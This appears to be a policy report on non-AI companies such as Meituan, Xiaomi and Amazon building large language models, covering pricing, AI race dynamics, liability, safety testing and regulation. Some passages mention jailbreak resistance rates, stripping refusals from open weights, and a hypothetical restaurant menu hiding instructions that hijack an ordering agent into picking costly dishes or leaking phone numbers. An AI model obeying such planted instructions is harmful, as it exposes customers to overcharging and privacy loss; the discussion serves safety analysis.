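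Running costs have also fallen. In LongCat-2.5, Meituan uses 4 bits instead of 8 for each number stored in the model's experts or passing through them. 秦 reports that each chip can then process about 40% more tokens in the same time. That would lower the chip cost per token by about 29%. Securities Daily's *技术突破驱动成本下降 多款国产大模型宣布降价* (2026) attributes the price cuts that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent Cloud made around June, some by more than 90%, to technical advances.

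Xiaomi's *Pricing and Rate Limits*, an older price list, shows how much the company has since cut its prices. MiMo-V2.5-Pro used to cost 7 yuan per million input tokens and 21 yuan per million output tokens, and twice as much for very long inputs. The new prices are 3 and 6 yuan. The price of cached input fell the most, by about 98%, from 1.40 yuan to about 0.03. Running costs can hardly have fallen that much in a few weeks, so part of the cut must have come out of Xiaomi's margin. The new prices are identical to DeepSeek's, which suggests that one company matched the other, and DeepSeek probably set them first.

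The subsidy is in the cost of developing the model, which the outside hosts never had to pay. A company that lives from selling tokens has to recover that cost as well:

lowest lasting price = running cost per token + yearly development cost / tokens sold per year

A lab that spends $300 million a year on development, roughly what Z.ai spent on research in 2024, and sells a trillion tokens a day must charge about 82 cents per million tokens above its running costs to break even, so it can't match Xiaomi's prices. If it sells ten trillion a day, it needs only 8 cents. Xiaomi can leave development costs out of its prices for as long as its phone and car businesses cover them, so it can keep prices at a level where a small lab would eventually run out of money.

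DeepSeek charges the same price, though it has no phone business. It may have enough customers to spread the cost, or owners who don't yet demand a profit. So companies from outside the AI sector are not the only ones that can keep prices below the full cost of a model.

### What has happened to the AI labs?

Z.ai published accounts before its Hong Kong listing showing that in 2022 it kept 76% of its revenue from cloud customers after paying the direct costs of serving them. That gross margin fell to 3% in 2024 and to slightly below zero in the first half of 2025.

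Meituan and Xiaomi can't have caused this fall in prices, because neither had released a large model by then. DeepSeek started a price war in China in May 2024, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent joined within weeks. Alibaba is also from outside the AI sector, so AI companies did face competition from companies with other income, but mostly from those that already sold cloud computing.

Z.ai survived the price war because about 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, which was much more profitable. MiniMax, another Chinese lab that went public the same week, earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China. Its overall gross margin rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in the first nine months of 2025.

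Some labs have raised prices since Meituan and Xiaomi entered the market. Z.ai raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30% in February 2026, two months after Xiaomi released its first large model. Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5 in January, and more than three times as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It now charges the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. A lab can apparently ignore Xiaomi's prices if its model is clearly better, but not if it is no better than Xiaomi's MiMo or Meituan's LongCat. Z.ai may be in the second position, since its model scored about the same as LongCat-2.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

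Labs that publish their weights also face competition from other companies that host their models. By late October, 36 providers were selling access to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, at output prices from $1.50 to about $8 per million tokens, according to *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Even if Meituan and Xiaomi left the market, Z.ai would still compete with these providers.

Prices across the whole market show no clear effect either. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open ones. The best estimate is that this ratio has grown by about 20% a year since 2023, but the data fit anything from a fall of 23% a year to a rise of 86%. The analysis doesn't adjust for quality, so it could miss a real change, such as buyers getting a much better model for the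 same money.

Some customers have moved to models from outside companies. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he praised as fast and cheap. Airbnb also used OpenAI's models, but less often in its finished products. Labs lose revenue when customers switch, though the cheaper model can just as well come from DeepSeek.

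### Competition for researchers and chips

Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, a well-known researcher, from a lab. Chinese media had reported a year earlier that Lei Jun was offering Luo about 10 million yuan a year. Few labs without a rich investor can match such pay for many people. But staff also leave companies outside the AI sector. Yuan Jinhui, whose company OneFlow became part of Meituan, later founded SiliconFlow, which hosts open models for other developers.

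Chips are scarcer than researchers, since neither Huawei nor Nvidia can supply as many as Chinese developers want. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Meituan's cluster would equal about 4% of that output if it consists of 25,000 complete 910Cs, or 8% if it has 50,000. Alibaba and Tencent buy many more chips than Meituan, but labs can rent some of theirs, while Meituan's are unavailable to labs even when idle.

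### Meituan owns part of its competitors

Meituan competes with Z.ai and Moonshot and holds shares in both. Ant Group, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build their own models and have invested in Z.ai. In October 2023, Z.ai said it had raised more than 2.5 billion yuan that year from investors that included Meituan and these four companies.

In theory, a stake in a competitor weakens the incentive to undercut it. Meituan owns 3.86% of Z.ai, so it bears 3.86 yuan of every 100 yuan of profit that Z.ai loses, which is too little to change Meituan's prices. The market value of the shares matters more. The group of investments that includes Z.ai gained 22.2 billion yuan in one quarter, while selling a trillion tokens a day at $1 per million would bring Meituan only about 2.4 billion yuan a year. If cheap LongCat tokens frightened investors enough to reverse 11% of that gain, the loss would equal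 a year of those sales. A price war over tokens therefore makes little financial sense for Meituan, although LongCat alone is unlikely to move Z.ai's share price that far.

Alibaba owns part of Moonshot but also competes with it, selling Qwen to many of the same customers. It disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, although later investors have probably reduced that share. A shareholder of that size can influence a company's decisions. If Alibaba persuaded Moonshot to stop publishing its weights, for example, Meituan would lose one of its alternatives to Qwen.

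### More developers or more powerful platforms?

One view is that outside companies spread power over AI among more developers. A customer who dislikes Moonshot's price or Alibaba's influence can download a strong model from Meituan or Xiaomi. Because the weights are free, neither company can later raise the price much or take the model away.

The opposite view is that companies that already dominate food delivery, payments or online shopping are extending their reach. Unlike an AI lab with a better model, they can cover years of losses, put an assistant in front of hundreds of millions of existing users and keep other companies' assistants off their platforms.

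Both views are right, but about different products. Outside companies are helping to make models easier to replace, and anyone can copy LongCat. Access to customers is not becoming easier to replace, because nobody can copy WeChat's user base or Amazon's shop. If the profits in AI come mainly from selling tokens, entry by outside companies reduces concentration. If they come from deciding which restaurant or shop gets an order, the same companies become stronger, and their free models weaken the labs that might have challenged them.

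Competition authorities have so far concentrated on these companies' older businesses rather than the prices of their language models. China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and Meituan 3.4 billion in 2021 for pressing merchants not to use rival platforms. In January 2026, the Chinese government opened an inquiry into competition in food delivery after the subsidy war. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 over its treatment of sellers and rival shops.

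British and American regulators have examined Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that it could not open a full merger investigation, because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small. In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. It warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and staff, and costly for the labs to change cloud suppliers, but it did not accuse Amazon of breaking the law.

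An antitrust case against cheap models would be difficult. Under American law, a plaintiff has to show that a company sold below cost and was likely to recover the loss later by raising prices. Xiaomi's price seems to cover its running costs, and because the weights are public, other hosts would undercut any later increase. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids selling below cost without good reason, but only by companies that dominate the relevant market. Meituan may dominate food delivery but not language models. The case would be much stronger if Meituan required restaurants to use Miaoshou in order to appear in its app, because it would then be using its power over deliveries to sell AI.

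### Would more developers mean less safety?

More developers can also affect how carefully each one works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team gains by taking fewer precautions.

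A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team wins one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and on those occasions it now runs a greater risk. The gain and the loss balance when

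s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Each team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), or takes complete precautions if that value is above 1. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With the same values of μ and e, their formulas give these risks:

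| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

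More teams do not always increase the risk. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take chances, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

### Does the race model fit a delivery company?

The race model fits Meituan badly because it assumes that one team wins everything and the others get nothing for their work. A company that wants an assistant for restaurants can use an AI model that is five months behind the best, and several companies can have such AI models at once. Meituan can even benefit when another developer succeeds, because it can download the resulting AI model or gain from its shares in Moonshot and Z.ai. Its "enmity", the race model's term for how much a team minds a rival winning, is therefore close to zero.

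With five teams and μ = 1, every team takes complete precautions once enmity (e) is 0.2 or lower. But this result requires all five teams to care that little about winning, and Meituan's entry does not make OpenAI and Anthropic care less about beating each other.

The version with public capabilities is closest to the current situation, since developers can see one another's test scores and try one another's models. In that version, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. Developers further back have no effect, however many there are. Meituan, Xiaomi and Amazon trail Anthropic and other labs, so by this reasoning their entry hardly changes how much risk the leaders take. That would change if one of them caught up with the top two.

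The model leaves out other reasons for taking or skipping precautions. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. Meituan has a commercial reason to stop an agent from ordering the wrong meal, but less reason to stop LongCat from helping with a cyberattack, because someone else suffers the damage. The model assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster, but a company that publishes weights and never deals with the users may lose little beyond some reputation, or face a lawsuit if a court holds it responsible, so it can be careless even if it stays out of the race.

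In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, publishing AI models has two opposite effects on safety. They recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity between teams. But every published model and test score also shows teams how they compare with their rivals, which can increase the danger.

### Other ways to speed up the race

Outside companies can accelerate AI without coming close to winning the AI race, for example by publishing what they learn. Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-V2.6 describes reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. According to Franzen, the Pro version made about 750,000 attempts in under six days for $2.62 million, or about $3.50 per attempt. Generating the attempts took 44% of the money, updating the model took about as much, and grading took 13%. A competing team can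 use these figures to plan its own training and avoid some expensive experiments.

Meituan has published similar details. DoNews' *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (2026) describes how Meituan trained the model to avoid pointless tool calls and repeated reasoning. Both companies probably help other followers more than the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models and larger research teams, so they probably know most of this already. A smaller developer can start from the published weights and skip pre-training.

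If followers catch up faster, the leading labs may release new models sooner, with less time for testing. After DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will pull up some releases". But R1 came from an AI lab and seemed to match OpenAI's best public model on many tests. No leading lab is known to have brought forward a release because of LongCat, MiMo or Ergo. Anthropic also has closer rivals, including OpenAI and Google.

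Meituan's use of Chinese chips may matter more than the quality of its model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Huawei had trained large models on its own chips, but a chipmaker can assign its best engineers to the job. Meituan's result suggests that a customer can also train large models on Chinese chips, and on a larger scale. Other Chinese developers can now plan training runs on these chips with less fear of wasting money, and some of the software they need is public.

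The result doesn't increase the supply of chips, though. Meituan needed several times as many chips as it would have if it had used Nvidia's newest, and if other developers copy it, they will compete for the same limited supply. US export controls would then still slow Chinese developers by making each training run larger and more expensive, though not impossible.

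## How carefully do they test models before release?

Amazon has published tests of whether one of its models could help people build weapons or attack computers. Meituan has published tests of how its first large model responds to harmful requests, but its model card for the larger LongCat-2.0 contains no safety results. Companies can run tests without publishing them, so these documents show only the minimum testing a company has done.

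### What could a careless release cost?

A company with a large existing business has more to lose than a start-up. Meituan's revenue in 2025 was about 366 billion yuan, so a regulator that suspended its services for a day would put roughly a billion yuan at risk. In July 2021, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app while they investigated how it handled data. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

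Investors can react even faster. In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed. Its driver-assistance system had been steering seconds earlier. Xiaomi's shares fell by more than 5% in a day, before anyone had established the cause. The system was separate from Xiaomi's MiMo language models, but a serious failure of an assistant in a phone or car could also hurt sales.

Lawsuits also threaten rich companies more than poor ones. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines firms that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most it can lose. It therefore spends too little on preventing accidents.

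Suppose a faulty model has a 1% chance of causing 1 billion yuan of harm, and a test that costs 2 million yuan would halve that chance. The test prevents an expected 5 million yuan of harm, so it is worth running. The table shows each developer's expected cost, in millions of yuan, if courts make it pay for any harm up to the value of its assets.

| Developer | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
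| Start-up with assets of 300 million yuan | 1% × 300 = 3.0 | 2 + 0.5% × 300 = 3.5 |
| Company that can pay the full 1 billion | 1% × 1,000 = 10.0 | 2 + 0.5% × 1,000 = 7.0 |

Running the test saves the rich company money but costs the start-up more than it saves. Liability insurance might not help, because the start-up may prefer not to buy it. If it bought full cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

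Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The start-up would then run the test, because paying 2 million yuan for it would remove a liability with an expected cost of 3 million. But this works only if courts can decide what counts as reasonable testing, which is difficult when developers disagree about which tests to run.

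Later economists found cases in which poor firms take too much care. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, note that Shavell's original model treated precautions as non-monetary. If a firm would probably lose everything in an accident, money it spends on precautions costs it less than it seems, because it might have lost that money anyway. In the example, this would change the start-up's expected cost by only about 10,000 yuan, because an accident is unlikely.

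By this argument, Meituan and Amazon have a stronger reason to be careful than a small AI lab does. The difference is smaller when they are compared with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have raised tens of billions of dollars. No company, not even Amazon, could pay for the worst harms, such as a pandemic that someone started with its model's help.

### Harm that is hard to trace

Even a rich developer pays no damages if nobody can connect it to the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. It is especially serious for open-weight models, because a criminal can download one such as Meituan's LongCat, remove its refusals and run it on a private machine. Meituan would have no record of what the criminal asked, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used.

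If courts traced the harm to the developer one time in ten, the rich company's expected cost in the example would be 1 million yuan without the test and 2.5 million with it, so it would skip the test too. A developer's wealth may therefore do little to make the developer careful about models that people download.

A company worried about its reputation has the most reason to test for faults that customers or officials can see, such as a leaked address or a banned political answer. That worry gives Meituan little reason to check whether LongCat can help someone make a biological weapon.

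A company that builds a model to support its other businesses may also assign fewer staff to safety. An AI lab that wants to sell to banks or hospitals has to answer their questions about safety. Meituan's delivery division cannot switch to another company's model as easily as those customers can, and it mostly needs a model that does its own tasks reliably. Amazon is more like an AI lab in this respect, because AWS sells its Nova models to other firms.

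### How Meituan trained and tested LongCat

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes a safety programme for Meituan's first large model. Meituan wrote a content policy with more than 40 categories of request. For each category, the model should give one of five responses: answer, answer within guidelines, refuse gently, refuse gently with guidelines, or refuse outright.

To build training examples, Meituan collected questions from public text, government question-and-answer material and its own risk reports. It also had language models write questions designed to get past the rules. Software sorted the questions into categories, and people checked the results. Meituan then generated a suitable answer to each question, and people reviewed the answers before training.

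For the tests, Meituan wrote private questions in four areas: "harmful" (subjects such as violence, hate speech and self-harm), "criminal" (illegal activity and terrorism), misinformation and privacy. Higher scores are better.

| Test | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 84.0 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
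| Criminal | 91.2 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 87.6 |
| Misinformation | 81.7 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
| Privacy | 94.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

LongCat-Flash came first in two areas and last in privacy. The privacy result may rest on very few answers. All the privacy scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, in which LongCat failed five and DeepSeek failed one.

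The American models' low scores do not show that they are more dangerous, because Meituan wrote the questions and trained LongCat to follow the company's own content policy. A model that follows different rules, such as on when to refuse political questions, could lose points without helping anyone do harm. But the test does not simply favour Chinese models, since Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored lowest in three of the four areas.

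Meituan published less about the safety of its next flagship, LongCat-2.0. The model card reports no safety tests and tells developers to "carefully assess accuracy, safety, and fairness" before they use the model in sensitive situations. A bank that builds a customer service agent can reasonably check how the agent treats its customers. But the bank is much less able than Meituan to find out whether LongCat-2.0 can help with a cyberattack, and it has little reason to try.

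The nine tests that Meituan announced for LongCat-2.5 covered programming, general agent tasks and visual agent tasks, 秦 reports. None of them tested safety.

LongCat's public trials were no substitute for misuse testing. Thousands of programmers can reveal how often an agent breaks a build or deletes the wrong file, but most of them aren't trying to misuse it, and anyone who is has no reason to tell Meituan.

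### Can a model refuse, and could it help?

LongCat-Flash's safety tests check whether the model refuses harmful requests. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help if it did not refuse. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a user can download one and train out its refusals at little cost while leaving its knowledge intact.

The table compares what developers published about four models from 2025 and about LongCat-2.0. "No" means the document reports no such test, though the developer may have run one privately. The last column is based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the companies that have published a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models for severe dangers and acting on the results.

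| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Cyberattack skills | Help with biological weapons | Deception or loss of control | Outside testers | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only automated AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Yes | Refusals only | Refusals only | No | No | No |
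| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon tested Nova Premier for three dangerous abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and doing AI research without people. It used automated tests, attacks on the model by experts, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps by comparing a group that works on a task with it to a group that works without it. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. It published the full evaluation in July 2025, about two months after the release, so the first customers had to rely on Amazon's conclusion without seeing the full evaluation.

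Amazon's closest counterpart in the table is therefore Anthropic, and Meituan's is Moonshot. But Moonshot has since gone further by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

Unlike a refusal, missing knowledge stays missing after someone downloads the model, unless they train it on the subject again. But Kimi's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Many of the skills an attacker needs are ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot doesn't want to remove. Meituan would face the same problem with LongCat, because programming is one of the main abilities it promotes.

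### What did they promise?

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several others joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them.

Amazon and Naver, two of the signatories that earn most of their money outside AI, kept this promise. Naver published its framework in June 2024 and Amazon in February 2025. Amazon's framework commits the company not to release a model that crosses a danger threshold without suitable safeguards. That commitment is harder to meet for an open model such as Ergo than for Nova, because a filter on Amazon's servers does not protect a copy on someone else's, so the open model itself has to stay below the threshold.

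Some AI labs did worse. Z.ai and the French lab Mistral also signed, but neither had published a full framework by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies included no Chinese developers.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to give staff responsibility for safety, test models for dangers before release and be more open about their work. Alibaba seems to have kept the first promise, but there is much less evidence of greater openness. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and the other in its security team.

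A framework doesn't guarantee careful testing either. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and many frameworks lack measurable thresholds or don't say who can stop a release. Amazon's framework is useful mainly because outsiders can compare it with what Amazon later does.

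### What outsiders have found

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only 31 models had a published result specific to that model, and nine of those had one by the day of release. For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety information.

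A small variant of an existing model counts as much as a new flagship here. The result would look better if the count covered only flagships, because developers often test one model and then publish many versions of it. Still, nine in 857 is very few. LongCat-Flash would probably have been a tenth, since Meituan published its report with the model.

The nine developers counted were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The first four had large businesses before they built language models, but the published totals don't separate them from the five AI labs. The count did not include Meituan, Xiaomi or Ant Group.

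The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). In July 2026, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
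| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Alibaba is the only company in the table from the core group of outside companies. The reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. They were more positive about other parts of its work and noted that it discloses more than other Chinese developers about how its models misbehave.

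The grades partly depend on how much a company cooperates with the institute and shares its views. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey, which Alibaba did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. But these indicators are graded separately from risk assessment, so they don't explain Alibaba's F in that category.

Safety test results vary widely between models, even those from the same company. The firm Holistic AI measured how often models answered safely and how often they resisted jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 32B resisted 84% of jailbreaks, but the company's QwQ-32B resisted only 32%. Kimi K2 resisted 42%. MiniMax M2, an open-weight model from a Chinese AI lab, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 resisted all of them.

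Two Alibaba models differed more from each other than most of the developers did from one another. A company's overall grade is a poor guide to the safety of a particular model, so a buyer needs results for the exact version.

Government testers have looked for more serious dangers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyberattacks and that it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models that CAISI had tested. In hijacking, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. CAISI pointed out that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

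Hijacking is particularly relevant to Meituan because a restaurant could hide an instruction in its menu for an assistant to choose the most expensive dish or send the restaurant the customer's phone number. Meituan's published tests of LongCat-Flash do not cover this, because they use questions from users rather than hostile text that an agent finds during a task.

In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a tester affiliated with the Chinese government, published tests of 15 models from three companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's work has found serious risks, but most of the reported results don't name the model. Leaving out the names may persuade more companies to take part. But it also means customers can't tell whether a weak result belongs to DeepSeek or another company, so the result doesn't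 hurt the company's reputation with them.

The institute's 2026 grades don't cover Meituan, Xiaomi, Ant Group or Amazon. They also leave out Moonshot, so the gap isn't limited to companies outside the AI sector. But three of the four outside companies publish very large open models that few third parties check for safety. As a result, they face less public pressure to improve than Alibaba, which received a bad grade.

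### Company type, country or open weights?

Whether a company has an older business explains little about how much testing it publishes. Amazon and Meituan both have one, but they differ widely in what they publish. Alibaba, which also has one, and the AI lab Z.ai received almost identical scores from the institute's reviewers. If fear of lawsuits and lost customers made companies publish more tests, Alibaba should have scored clearly higher than Z.ai.

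A developer's country explains more. Chinese developers rarely publish tests for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but Alibaba and Z.ai did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include how models handle harmful requests. An earlier edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), attributed some of the Chinese companies' strengths to domestic rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. LongCat-Flash fits this pattern. Meituan put considerable work into deciding what the model should say but published nothing about what it could help an expert do.

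The effects of openness and country on scores are hard to separate, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. Mistral, a European company that publishes many of its models' weights, received the lowest score of all, which suggests that openness matters too. But MiniMax shows that an open model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as a closed one, at least until someone alters it. And xAI, which keeps its best models closed, scored below both Alibaba and Z.ai.

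Open release should make developers test more, since they cannot take a model back after people have downloaded it. Yet many test less. This fits the tracing problem, because developers who release a model openly give up control of it but also avoid much of the blame for what it does.

These differences probably best reflect what governments, customers and competitors in each country expect. Amazon sells models to American companies that can compare its documents with Anthropic's. Meituan's main competitors publish little about severe dangers, so Meituan does not look careless beside them. These expectations could change even if the same companies keep building the models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. Moonshot's filtering is an early example, and it puts some pressure on Meituan because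 customers can now ask why LongCat's developers have not reported doing the same.

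## Which laws apply to them?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering Meituan among laws outside China on large AI models. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 with almost exactly the amount of compute above which the Act imposes its strictest duties. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, and no Meituan, Xiaomi or Ant Group model with known training compute reaches it. China checks what AI services tell the public and plans to control exports of its most powerful models.

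### Compute, revenue and place

Some rules apply only to models that took more than a set amount of compute to train. Lawmakers use compute as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model will be. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, so they know which rules to expect.

The American state laws impose their most expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meituan takes in that much in less than four days, nearly all of it from its older businesses. The AI lab Z.ai had less than $50 million in revenue in 2024.

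Whether most laws apply also depends on where people can use the model. Under the AI Act, a model is on the European market once people there can get it by download, through an API or inside an app, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meituan therefore doesn't need an office or a delivery business in Europe to come under the Act.

The table applies the compute limits to named models. Most of the estimates cover only pre-training. The Standard reports that the smaller MiMo-V2.5 has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 48 trillion tokens. It therefore needed less compute than the Pro version, even though it was trained on far more text.

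| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU limit (10²⁵) | US state limit (10²⁶) | China's draft export limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Exempt, already public |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Exempt, already public |
| Ling-1T | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Exempt, already public |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Exempt, already public |
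| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | On the line | Below | Exempt, already public |
| LongCat-2.5 | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably above | Below | Public since November 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over the size limit, but the open version is exempt |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply |

All five companies easily pass the American revenue test, so compute decides whether the state laws apply to them.

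### Is LongCat-2.0 above the European line?

Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the European market. Small changes in the estimate move LongCat-2.0 from one side of the line to the other:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 billion active parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 1.008 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
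| 47.5 billion active parameters, which still rounds to 48 | 0.998 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 billion of the 48 only looked up in a table, with almost no arithmetic | 0.987 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 36 trillion tokens | 1.037 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2% extra for attention | 1.028 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 5% extra for post-training | 1.058 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The last row matters because the presumption is based on cumulative compute, which includes later training (Commission guidelines, copy published by PPC Land, 2025). The Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Meituan reports training LongCat-2.0 on "more than" 35 trillion tokens, with dedicated post-training for programming and agent tasks. The model is therefore probably just above the threshold, but only Meituan has the exact figures.

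LongCat-2.5 is a clearer case if Meituan continued training from LongCat-2.0. Another three to five trillion tokens would bring the total training compute to 1.09 to 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro would need about 47% more compute to reach the threshold. Xiaomi spent $2.62 million on a reinforcement learning run for its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If a chip rents for $5 an hour and performs 470 trillion operations per second, that money buys about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding this to the older model's pre-training compute gives roughly 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. The real total could be higher, because Xiaomi may have trained the newer model further in other ways.

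Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. 虎嗅's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) gives a limit of 70 billion parameters for Chinese models, but the Commission's explanation of the presumption does not include this limit.

### What changes at the line?

The AI Act has lighter duties for models well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. The Commission generally expects these rules to apply from about 10²³ FLOP. All the models in the table with known figures are far above that level.

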